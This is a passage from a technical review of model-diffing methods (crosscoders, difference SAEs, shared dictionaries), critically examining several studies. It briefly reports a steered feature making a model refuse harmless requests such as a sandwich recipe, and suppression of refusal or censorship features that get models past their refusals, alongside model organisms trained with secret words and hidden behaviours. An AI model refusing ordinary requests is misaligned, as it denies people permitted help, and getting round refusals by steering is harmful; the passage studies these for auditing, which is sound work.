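Narrow finetuning makes the competition especially severe. It changes the activations very little, so the features behind the new behaviour barely reduce the reconstruction error. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues therefore adds a term that measures how well the dictionary predicts the difference between the two models. If A is the base model, B the finetuned model and $N$ the group of non-shared features, the term is

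$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\left(\mathbf{x}^B - \mathbf{x}^A\right) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\left(\mathbf{d}_i^B - \mathbf{d}_i^A\right)\right\|^2$$

Kassem and colleagues add this term to the usual loss with a weight of 0.005, because larger weights made reconstruction worse. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features, which are allowed to be active more often, and the other 80% for non-shared features. The sum in this term leaves out the shared features, so only the non-shared ones can explain the difference.

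Kassem and colleagues also add training text that brings out the differences between the base and finetuned models. They sample 200,000 ordinary prompts, have the base model answer half of them and the finetuned model answer the rest, and run every prompt and answer through both models. This contrastive text makes up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. They normally include the finetuning data as well, but the method doesn't need it. Removing it in two test cases didn't change the results much.

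They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. Six gave broadly harmful answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Two treated a false fact as true, one kept a word secret, and one preferred cats after training on sequences of numbers. The researchers steered each model with its top three features.

The Delta-Crosscoder found a feature behind the trained behaviour in all ten models. Designated shared features succeeded in six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder in four or five (the paper gives both figures). The failures are misses, because the method found no working feature, although Kassem and colleagues call them "false positives". The paper does not include results for a DFC, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the difference term and how much from reserving entries.

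Within each list of three, usually only the top feature had an effect, which is a low hit rate, but checking three features takes little work. Some of these features could also produce the behaviour in the base model. The base model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but accepted it when steered with the feature from the model trained on false baking advice. Kassem and colleagues interpret such cases as an ability that the base model already had but didn't normally use. An extreme relative decoder norm therefore doesn't show that the base model can't use the direction.

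To test for invented differences, they trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none counted as exclusive to one copy. This is the kind of null test proposed in the previous section, but a Delta-Crosscoder can pass it easily. The activation difference between identical copies is always zero, so the added term pushes the two decoder vectors of every non-shared feature together. Comparing two finetuning runs with different random seeds would be a harder test.

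The difference term had little effect on reconstruction for most of the models, but its effect on dead features varied widely:

| Model organism | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extreme sports advice | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.1% |
| Gemma, secret word | 16.4% | 18.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen, extreme sports advice | 22.4% | 23.2% | 13.0% |
| Llama, false baking advice | 55.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
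| Qwen, liking for cats | 64.2% | 9.5% | 8.3% |

In the Qwen model with a preference for cats, almost two thirds of the features were dead, and the Delta-Crosscoder explained 76% of the variance, compared with 79–80% for the other methods. Steering also had its weakest effect in this model.

Researchers can also study narrow finetuning without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show that simple tools applied to the activation differences can reveal what the finetuning was about. In their method, an AI agent reads these differences and questions the model. The Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as this method on false facts, harmful advice and the secret word, but worse on the liking for cats. Its advantage is a short list of features that a reviewer can examine without an agent.

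### Training on the difference alone

A simpler approach is to drop the shared features. A difference SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on $\mathbf{x}^B - \mathbf{x}^A$, the finetuned model's activation minus the base model's on the same text. Subtraction removes any concept that both models represent in the same direction and at the same strength, so every dictionary entry can describe a change.

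*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares this with the BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The comparison uses the hybrid test from the previous section, which adds a vector to the base activation and measures how much of the gap to the chat model's predictions this closes.

| What the test adds to the base activation | Difference SAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
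| The reconstructed difference | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the difference it failed to reconstruct | 30% | 60% |

Using only the features that Latent Scaling marked as strongly chat-specific, the difference SAE closed roughly 40–60% of the gap, compared with 10–20% for the crosscoder. The difference SAE had many more such features, but a version with only 2,304 features in total kept this lead, closing 37–55% of the gap with its chat-specific features and 82% with all of them.

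The comparison favours the difference SAE in one respect, because the test measures the quantity that it was trained to rebuild. A crosscoder is trained to rebuild each activation. If its errors in the two models are $\mathbf{e}^A$ and $\mathbf{e}^B$, its error in the difference is $\mathbf{e}^B - \mathbf{e}^A$, and

$$\|\mathbf{e}^B - \mathbf{e}^A\|^2 = \|\mathbf{e}^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{e}^B\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{e}^A \cdot \mathbf{e}^B$$

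Ordinary crosscoder training ignores how the reconstruction errors in the two models relate to each other. Equal errors cancel in the difference between the activations, but if the errors point in opposite directions, the crosscoder reconstructs the difference much worse than either activation. A reply under the post proposes adding a term for this to the crosscoder's loss with an adjustable weight, which would allow designs between a crosscoder and something close to a difference SAE. Nobody had tried it at the time. The Delta-Crosscoder later added its own difference term. A difference SAE would still be better for someone who wants to know what finetuning changed, because the difference is what they want to explain.

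Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 features on the same layer at about the same time. They looked for places where the two models' predictions differed most and for the features that accounted for most of the gap. One feature mainly suppressed a phrase. A hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones continued the greeting "I'm here to help with any questions" with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs, and steering with the feature reduced this to 2%. They also found a role-play feature, and steering against it stopped the chat model from playing a character. They describe these results, from a two-week project, as preliminary.

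A difference SAE doesn't list what the models share. It can't locate a known warning sign from the old model in the new one, which is the other purpose of a joint dictionary. A feature in the difference also doesn't show whether the chat model has a new concept or uses an old one more strongly.

### Why subtraction needs a common coordinate system

Subtracting activations only makes sense if the two models have the same width and a given direction represents the same concept in both. In the first section's example, a rotated copy of a model represents flattery along (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), so subtracting the original's activation from the copy's gives (−1, 1) whenever flattery appears. A difference SAE would learn a feature for flattery, which would wrongly indicate a change. Most other concepts would also fail to cancel.

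Subtracting activations works between a base model and its finetuned version because the two share coordinates, and the Delta-Crosscoder relies on this too. Researchers could extend both methods to Llama and Qwen by first learning a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. But every error in that map would become part of the difference, so the dictionary would learn features for the errors as well as for the real differences between the models.

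## Comparing models of different architectures

Unlike a difference SAE, a crosscoder can compare models with unrelated coordinate systems. Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In each comparison, they found a few features that control politically or legally sensitive behaviour in only one of the two models. They also found thousands of exclusive features that don't reflect any meaningful difference, and their test for exclusivity can't reliably tell these from the meaningful ones.

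### From 131,072 features to a handful

For each pair, they trained a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) with 131,072 features, 5% of them reserved for each model. They then narrowed down the reserved features in four steps:

1. Claude 4.1 Opus read the ten texts on which a feature fired most strongly and wrote a short explanation of the feature.
2. Claude used the explanation to tell ten such texts from ten random ones. The feature counted as interpretable if at least 80% of the answers were right.
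3. Claude flagged features that might relate to harmful behaviour, such as deception, censorship or violence.
4. The researchers picked promising features from the flagged ones and steered the model with them.

The prompt for the third step contained a fixed list of concerns, plus a catch-all for other worrying patterns. The list, which people wrote, therefore still influences which differences get a closer look. Model diffing is meant to avoid this weakness of ordinary evaluations.

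These are the main features that survived all four steps:

| Model | Feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Amplified: pro-government statements. Suppressed: the model discusses Tiananmen Square, which it normally refuses to do |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Amplified: claims of American superiority. Suppressed: no clear effect |
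| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Amplified: the model claims to be ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Amplified: refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe. Suppressed: attempts song lyrics it would normally refuse |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Much the same as in Qwen3-8B |

Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and Chinese lending to developing countries. When the researchers amplified one of these and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen produced text in line with the government's position on that subject.

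When the copyright feature was suppressed, GPT-OSS mostly made up the requested text, and its answers became much less coherent. The feature seems to control refusal rather than the model's memory of the protected text.

To measure these effects, they steered with each main feature at a range of strengths on 30 prompts, and Claude rated every answer from 1 to 5 for the relevant behaviour and for coherence. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, the ratings changed with steering strength in the model that had the feature and hardly changed in the other. When they steered on questions about other countries, Qwen still brought up the Communist Party and Llama still brought up American greatness, so these features are not general ones for propaganda or national pride.

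The missing effect in the other model may not mean that the model lacks the concept. A reserved feature has no decoder vector in that model, so the direction used to steer it must have come from outside the crosscoder, presumably from the linear map described below. If the map is poor, steering will fail even when the model has the concept.

### How surprising the findings are

Jiralerspong and Bricken write that they expected ideological features like the political ones, because earlier work had reported that a DeepSeek model refuses questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Anthropic adds that the researchers chose the four models because these seemed well suited to testing whether the method could detect notable differences. The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find unknown differences, because the researchers did not know about the behaviour beforehand.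 It also matches how the models behave without steering, since the DeepSeek model readily tries to reproduce copyrighted material when asked.

Anthropic presents the second Communist Party feature as confirmation that the method consistently finds similar behaviours. But DeepSeek made the second model by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B. The two models probably inherited the behaviour from the same source, so this is weaker evidence than finding the feature in two unrelated models.

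### How the exclusivity score works

No one has a list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so the researchers needed another way to check whether a feature is exclusive. Their score relies on a form of model stitching that Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. For a feature of model A, the procedure is:

1. Train a linear map plus a constant shift from A's activations to B's, and another from B's to A's, on a separate set of paired activations. The loss rewards accurate predictions and maps that undo each other.
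2. Pass the feature's decoder vector through the first map to get a direction in model B.
3. Steer A with the original direction and B with the mapped one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Drop the feature if steering has no clear effect in A.
5. Have Claude rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects on the two models are, ignoring any loss of coherence.
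6. Subtract this rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer, and a score of 1 means it transferred almost perfectly. For example, steering Llama with a feature for floating islands made it describe itself as a floating island resort. Steering Qwen with the mapped direction made it repeat phrases such as "the user is the user", so the feature scored 5. A feature for three-dimensional vectors pushed both models towards mathematics and scored 2.

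Jiralerspong and Bricken used the score to compare the DFC with a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen. They sampled 500 features of each type from each crosscoder and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored 5. The scores of the standard crosscoder's exclusive features had two peaks, with many more features scoring 1. The shared features scored nearly the same in both designs.

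The two exclusive groups were not equivalent, though. The standard crosscoder's group was the 500 features for each model with the most extreme relative decoder norms (0.89 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen on average). These features still had decoder vectors in the other model, so it isn't surprising that more of them transferred. The researchers call the DFC's advantage an expected consequence of its design. Reserved features transferred less often than features that merely lean towards one model, but the comparison didn't measure how many reserved features reflect real differences between the models.

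### Why a failed transfer proves little

A feature can score 5 because model B lacks the concept or because the map sent the feature's direction to the wrong place. Chen and colleagues tested their maps only within families of models, such as the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and the maps were imperfect even there. When they ran text through the early layers of the smaller Gemma, mapped the activations into the larger one and ran its later layers, next-token prediction loss was 39% higher than when the larger model ran alone.

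They also transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. This worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. A lack of language ability in the second model probably doesn't explain the failures, since these were European languages that a model of this size can normally write. Llama and Qwen were trained by different companies on different data, so a map between them is likely to fail at least as often.

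The formula for the score has another possible problem. Suppose the map predicts model B's activation as $W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is model A's activation. Adding a direction $\mathbf{d}$ to $\mathbf{x}$ changes the prediction by

$$\left(W(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}) + \mathbf{b}\right) - \left(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}\right) = W\mathbf{d}$$

The constant shift $\mathbf{b}$ cancels when a direction is moved between models, so Chen and colleagues leave it out. Jiralerspong and Bricken include it in their formula for the score, $W\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{b}$. If their code follows this formula, every mapped direction contains the same extra vector, and a large $\mathbf{b}$ would push model B the same way whatever the feature. In three of their five published examples, Qwen ended up in loops about "the user". A common push could explain this, but Qwen may also do this under any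 steering that is too strong. Many features did transfer, so the shift can't have ruined the score completely.

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score depends on the choice of prompts, the quality of the map and Claude's judgement. They checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand. They also note that the steering filter may remove features with subtle effects.

The clearest evidence against reading too much into a score of 5 is the paper's random sample of features with that score. The Llama features included ones for descriptions of hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice. The Qwen features included ones for leap-year calculations, dowries and the web framework Django. Both models can certainly discuss hiking trails and Django. The political features highlighted in the paper all scored 5 too, but since a feature for hiking trails did the same, the score adds little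 to the case for them. The steering results are much better evidence for them.

### Which features recur

To see how much the results depend on chance, the researchers trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seed. The other two reserved 3% and 1%. The table shows how many of these runs found each feature:

| Feature | Three runs with 5% reserved | All five runs |
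|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese lending, "debt trap" (Qwen) | 2 | 3 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Falun Gong, COVID-19 origins, South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 each | 1 each |
| Native Americans, conservative opposition (Llama) | 1 each | 1 each |

The counts are somewhat generous because the researchers matched features by topic. In one run, the feature they counted as Communist Party alignment had an explanation about authoritarian governments in general and communist regimes in particular. In the run with 3% reserved, the closest match to American exceptionalism was a feature for political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics.

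Even so, the broad political difference between the models seems robust, while the narrower features depend on the seed and on how much space the design reserves. If a run with 5% reserved finds the Hong Kong feature two thirds of the time, three independent runs will all miss it only about 4% of the time. Running several seeds takes fairly little extra compute, since the activations have to be collected only once. But five features appeared in just one run each, which suggests that there are others that none of the runs found.

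The single training run of the standard crosscoder also produced a feature for authoritarian regimes and censorship, particularly in China. It ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so a reviewer who read just the 1,310 most extreme features, the number that the smallest DFC reserves, would have missed it.

### What most exclusive features are

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most features the method identifies as exclusive don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. In their main comparison, 5,129 of the features reserved for Qwen and 4,133 of those reserved for Llama were active and interpretable, too many to check by hand. Claude flagged 251 of the Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features.

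Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics, such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many were duplicated across the two models. For example, each model had its own "exclusive" features for manipulation and for attempts to bypass safety measures. Reserved entries make such duplicates likely. Both models refused prompts on these topics in similar ways. The researchers suspect that some of these features are false positives, and that the two models may produce the same refusals through different internal mechanisms.

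The researchers found no duplicates of the political features. No Llama feature encoded alignment with the Chinese government, and no Qwen feature promoted American exceptionalism. This is some evidence that those differences are real, though the political features are the ones they looked at most closely.

The low share of real differences limits what an auditor can conclude from any one feature. Suppose a comparison produces 5,000 interpretable features exclusive to the new model, and 25 of them reflect real differences in behaviour. An automated screen flags 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others, close to the share of Qwen features that Claude flagged. A transfer test like the exclusivity score then passes 90% of the flagged real ones and half of the other flagged features.

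| Stage | Real differences | Other features | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable exclusive features | 25 | 4,975 | 0.5% |
| After the automated screen | 20 | 249 | 7% |
| After the transfer test | 18 | 125 | 13% |

The auditor now has 143 features, and about one in eight is real. At an hour per feature, checking them all takes more than three weeks of full-time work and finds 18 real differences. Seven others never reach the auditor. If only 5 of the 5,000 features were real, about 3% of those that passed both tests would be real. These rates are made up, but they may not be pessimistic. Of the 602 features that Claude flagged in the real comparison, the researchers highlight five that had both a clear interpretation and a clear steering effect.

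In this example, a feature that passes both tests is still probably a false alarm, so the auditor needs a further test that false candidates rarely pass. The most direct is to ask both models about the topic and compare their answers. For a hiking-trail feature, this would take minutes, and the auditor could then drop the feature. For a behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions, such as a hidden trigger, the auditor might not know what to ask and would have to rely on steering.

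### Lacking a representation and lacking a concept

Even if an exclusive feature is labelled correctly, the other model may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no linear counterpart to Qwen's direction for Communist Party alignment.

According to Claude's explanation, the Qwen feature fires on text about Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists. Llama can surely recognise such text too. When the researchers amplified the feature, Qwen defended the government, and they named the feature after this behaviour. So the part exclusive to Qwen may be the link between the topic and a particular way of answering questions about it.

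*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, similarly recommends treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses that need further validation. Suppose researchers find a feature for confessing previous faults in a finetuned model but not in the original. The original could still have representations that would steer it towards confessing, and the finetuned model might not use its feature when it confesses.

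The claim that Llama has no linear counterpart is also stronger than the evidence for it. The crosscoder's training didn't require finding one, because a feature in Qwen's reserved group can't help to reconstruct Llama's activations. The exclusivity score tested only the direction that the map produced. A better test would be to train a linear classifier on Llama's activations to predict when the Qwen feature fires. If the classifier succeeded, Llama would have a direction that carries the same information, and the researchers could steer with it. If steering still didn't make Llama defend the Chinese government, they would have good evidence that the models share a representation of the topic but not the behaviour.

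This limits what a safety team can conclude from a missing feature. For example, if a new model lacks the old model's feature for dangerous chemistry, the team can't infer that the new model lacks the knowledge. It might represent the same knowledge across several features, or at a different layer from the one the crosscoder reads.

### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

The models above differ in size, training data and finetuning as well as architecture, so any of these could explain a difference between them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* isolates the architecture better. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati trained a small dense model and a small mixture-of-experts model from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. The researchers then trained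 crosscoders on the third layer of both.

The relative norms did not form the three clear clusters that appear in comparisons of a base model with its finetuned version. With cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, the researchers counted 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs because there are no gaps between the groups.

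They conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learned fewer and more specialised features. The counts are weak evidence for this, because a difference in activation scale between the two models would also shift the features towards one side. They had not examined what any of the features respond to, and they leave this to future work.

The paper also claims that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. This claim rests on cosine similarities near zero, which are weak evidence when the models were trained separately.

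A stranger result came from their best crosscoder, which made some features share a single decoder vector between the models. Among the other features that counted as shared, some had a similarity of about −1, meaning that their two vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions. Unrelated coordinates can't explain this, because random directions in a large space are almost never opposite. One possible explanation is the shared decoder vectors themselves. Suppose a concept has direction $\mathbf{a}$ in one model and $\mathbf{b}$ in the other. A feature with one vector for both models can add the average, $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})/2$. A second feature can then correct it by adding $(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})/2$ in the first model and the exact opposite in the second:

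$$\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{2} + \frac{\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}}{2} = \mathbf{a} \qquad\qquad \frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{2} - \frac{\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}}{2} = \mathbf{b}$$

The second feature's decoder vectors have equal length, so it would count as shared, with a similarity of −1. It would represent only the mismatch between the two coordinate systems, not a concept of its own. If this happened, some of the 18,940 shared features are a side effect of the crosscoder's design. Nobody has tested this, but one could check whether each of these features fires together with one of the features that have a single vector.

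### Later comparisons

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* applies crosscoders to models of different widths within one family. On-policy distillation trains a small model, the student, to match a larger teacher's predictions on text that the student generates. Yu, Ye and colleagues trained each crosscoder on three models: a 1.5-billion-parameter student before distillation, the same student afterwards, and a teacher. Two of their teachers had 7 billion parameters and activations more than twice as wide as the student's.

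They measured each model's share of a feature's total decoder length, corrected for width, and attributed a feature to one model if that model's share was above half. The two large teachers had only 42 and 30 features of their own, probably in part because the models all descend from Qwen. On these features, the student's share was 0.19 before distillation and 0.19 after, which leaves 0.62 for the teacher. The student's decoder vectors were therefore about 30% as long as the teacher's, so even these features would not count as exclusive under the stricter rules in earlier studies.

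They also point out that a crosscoder computes one strength for each feature from all the models together, so the strength can't show which model made the feature fire. The reserved features of a DFC avoid this because each depends on one model alone, but its shared features still have the problem. If a new model used a shared feature for flattery far more often than the old one did, a reviewer couldn't see this from the joint strengths.

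Other recent work uses a single dictionary for several unrelated model families. In *SharedSAE*, feature strengths correlate across four models 1.8 times as strongly as they do when the researchers train separate dictionaries and pair their features afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, after translating them into a common space. For 590 candidate features, the researchers compared the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical sets, so the top inputs for a typical candidate still differed partly between models.

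## One dictionary for several models, usable with one at a time

A safety team that has validated a feature will want to watch for it while running only one model. With a standard crosscoder, the team would have to run every model the dictionary covers on the same text, because the crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature from all the models' activations. Other designs compute separate strengths for each model and train the dictionary to use the same features across models. The dictionary can then be used with one model at a time, but this training can also make the models look more alike than they are.

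### Why a crosscoder needs every model present

In the earlier example of a crosscoder's encoder, contributions of 4 from model A and 2 from model B, with a bias of −1, gave a feature a strength of 5. Contributions of 2 and 4, or of 6 and 0, would also give 5, so a researcher can't tell from the strength whether a feature is more active in one model than in the other on a given text.

If the researcher supplies only model A's activation, the feature's strength drops from 5 to 3, so a BatchTopK crosscoder with a threshold of 4 would leave it out. Another feature might switch on by mistake because model B's negative score, which would normally keep it off, is missing.

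### Encoding with one model at a time

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary for several models in which a single model does the encoding at each step. Their universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) repeats this procedure:

1. Pick one model at random, encode a batch of its activations, and keep the strongest features for each input.
2. Rebuild every model's activation from those strengths, using a separate decoder for each model.
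3. Add up the errors, then update only the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

Each decoder therefore learns only from feature strengths that its own model's encoder computed, and each encoder must learn to produce strengths that all the decoders can use. After training, a researcher can run any encoder alone. The same feature can have a strength of 3 in one model and 0 in another on the same input, so researchers can compare the two directly.

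Thasarathan and colleagues tested this on the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2 (trained on images alone), SigLIP (trained to match images with text) and a ViT trained to classify images. When a feature fired in one model, it fired in all three on the same image patch only about a third of the time (27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the ViT). For the hundred or so most important features, the rate was 50–80%. Some features fired only in DINOv2, including ones for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

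### Making every model use the same features

Low agreement is a problem for anyone who wants one feature to stand for one concept in every model. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, argue that USAE lacks a mechanism to enforce agreement. Their method, SPARC, sums each feature's scores across the models and keeps the features with the highest totals. Every model must use these features, but each has its own strengths for them. Training also includes cross-reconstruction, which uses one model's strengths to rebuild another model's activation.

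They tested SPARC on DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each feature, they took the 50 inputs that activated it most strongly in each model and compared the labels of those inputs. A score of 1 means identical labels and 0 means no overlap:

| How the features are selected | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly, from the summed scores | 0.80 | 0.73 |
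| Separately for each model | 0.26 | 0.17 |

USAE scored 0.22 on the same test. Joint selection accounts for most of SPARC's improvement, but the feature strengths in this test also came from joint selection. On each input, the rule makes a feature available to all three models or to none, so part of the agreement follows from the rule. SPARC's selection uses scores from every model, so, like the crosscoder, it is hard to use when only one model is running.

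### How SharedSAE combines the two

*SharedSAE* uses joint selection for half of the training steps and lets a single random model select for the other half. For model $m$ with activation $\mathbf{x}^m$, the encoder first computes a list of scores and sets the negative ones to zero:

$$\mathbf{z}^m = W^m(\mathbf{x}^m - \mathbf{b}^m) + \mathbf{c}^m \qquad\qquad \mathbf{a}^m = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}^m)$$

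Here $W^m$, $\mathbf{b}^m$ and $\mathbf{c}^m$ are learned separately for each model. The method then chooses a set $I$ of $k$ features:

$$I = \begin{cases}\text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \mathbf{a}^m / \|\mathbf{a}^m\|\right) & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2} \\[4pt] \text{TopK}\left(\mathbf{a}^u\right) \text{ for one random model } u & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}\end{cases}$$

All the models use the same set, each with its own strengths. The first formula below rebuilds a model's activation from its own strengths, and the second rebuilds model $n$'s activation from model $m$'s strengths:

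$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m = \mathbf{b}^m + \sum_{i \in I} a_i^m\,\mathbf{d}_i^m \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{m \to n} = \mathbf{b}^n + \frac{\|\mathbf{z}^n\|}{\|\mathbf{z}^m\|}\sum_{i \in I} a_i^m\,\mathbf{d}_i^n$$

Training minimizes the average error of both kinds of reconstruction, plus a small term that revives dead features. Each error is relative to the length of the activation.

Dividing by $\|\mathbf{a}^m\|$ can change which feature is selected. Suppose there are three features and two models, and only one feature can be active. Model A's scores are 100, 90 and 0, and model B's are 0, 1 and 2. The raw totals are 100, 91 and 2, so feature 1 is selected, although model B doesn't use it. After each model's scores are divided by their norm, the totals are 0.74, 1.12 and 0.89, so feature 2 is selected, which both models use.

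The researchers removed the components one at a time, in an earlier and smaller version of the experiment:

- **Equal votes.** Without them, Gemma's scores dominated the selection, as described earlier.
- **Selection by one random model.** Without it, Gemma scored only 0.155 on reconstruction when it selected its own features. With it, Gemma scored 0.727.
- **Cross-reconstruction.** Without it, one model's strengths explained 4% of the variance in another model's activations. With it, they explained 60%. Each model's reconstruction of its own activations barely changed.
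- **Rescaling between models.** Without it, training failed. The cross-reconstructions were far worse than simply predicting the average activation.

The rescaling factor contains $\|\mathbf{z}^n\|$, which comes from the target model's own activation, so the published cross-reconstruction scores use some information about the activation being reconstructed. When the researchers replaced the factor with one learned number per model, the variance explained fell from 60% to 55%.

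These equations also make the method poor at finding differences between models. Training keeps every decoder vector at length 1, so the relative decoder norm is always 0.5. If model A had a concept that model B lacked, the concept's feature would still add a vector of length 1, scaled by the feature's strength, to model B's cross-reconstruction. A crosscoder could shrink that vector to zero, but here training can only choose the direction that adds the least error, which is probably the direction of something in model B that tends to occur on the same texts.

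### The test on four language models

The main experiment used base models from four families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The shared dictionary had 32,768 features, with 128 active per token. The experiment compared it with a dedicated sparse autoencoder for each model, and with USAE, SPARC and a crosscoder trained on the same four models.

The table gives the variance explained when one model selects the features. The last column measures how well the model predicts the next token when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. A value of 1 means that it predicts as well as before, and 0 means that it does no better than with a constant average activation.

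| Method | Mean of all four | Gemma | Mean of the other three | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.819 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.798 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.751 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.734 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.687 | 0.882 |

One shared dictionary did almost as well as four dedicated ones. SharedSAE scored 0.799 with joint selection and did no worse when used with one model at a time. SPARC's score fell from 0.732 to 0.613, mostly because of Gemma, whose activations differ most in scale from the others'. On the other three models, SPARC was only slightly behind USAE.

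The crosscoder's score is the hardest to interpret because the paper gives only one figure and doesn't separate joint from single-model selection. The low score may come partly from missing models and partly from Gemma's scale. A crosscoder trained with some of its inputs randomly hidden would be a better baseline, since SharedSAE was trained to work with one model and the crosscoder apparently wasn't.

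The SharedSAE team trained all the competing methods itself, using the released code for SPARC and its own versions of USAE and the crosscoder. The team says that no USAE code was available, but also that its version follows the released implementation step by step. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report using an official USAE implementation for their own comparison, so code probably was available.

Every method in this table trained on the same 3.9 million positions for up to 64 passes through the data, so the training budgets were fair. But the researchers developed SharedSAE on these four models, while they kept most of the original settings for USAE and SPARC, which came from work on images. So I would trust the small gap between SharedSAE and the dedicated autoencoders more than the exact size of its gap to USAE and SPARC.

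### False sharing

False sharing happens when the selection rule forces a feature to appear in several models together. In the example with three features, joint selection keeps feature 2 in both models, while separate selection would keep feature 1 in model A and feature 3 in model B. A researcher who saw only the joint result would conclude that both models rely on feature 2, although it is not the top-ranked feature in either.

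The effect is large enough to reverse a comparison between methods. For each feature, the researchers measured how well its strengths in one model correlated with its strengths in another across many positions in a text. Here are the medians:

| Method | Joint selection | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| USAE | not applicable | 0.000 |
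| Dedicated SAEs, paired afterwards | not applicable | 0.428 |

SPARC looks best under joint selection, which switches a feature off in every model at the same positions. This by itself raises the correlation. When each model selects its features separately, SharedSAE does much better than SPARC.

SPARC's median correlation of zero overstates the problem, though. At a typical position, its four models had 49 of their 128 selected features in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma alone used few of SPARC's features, about 7,700 compared with about 31,000 for OLMo-2, so pairs that include Gemma are measured on a small core of common features, where the correlations are 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs also include thousands of rare features on which the models disagree, and these bring the median down to zero.

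A fairer comparison takes the same number of frequently used features from each method. For each feature, the researchers counted how many of the 50 positions where it activated most strongly were the same in two models. The median was 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for USAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for the paired dedicated SAEs. SharedSAE still leads, but USAE is now close behind, and the paired dedicated SAEs, second in the table above, are last. These measurements also used less-trained versions of SPARC (8 passes through the data) and USAE (32 passes).

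Letting each model select features alone removes the forced agreement at test time, but the encoders have still learned to agree during training. Suppose model A has a feature for copyrighted lyrics and model B represents only song lyrics in general. Training would reward model B's encoder for firing whenever model A's does, so it would probably learn to fire on all lyrics. The two activation strengths would correlate well, and the mismatch would show only on traditional songs, which aren't copyrighted. Removing cross-reconstruction in the smaller experiment lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698, so some of the agreement comes from this training pressure.

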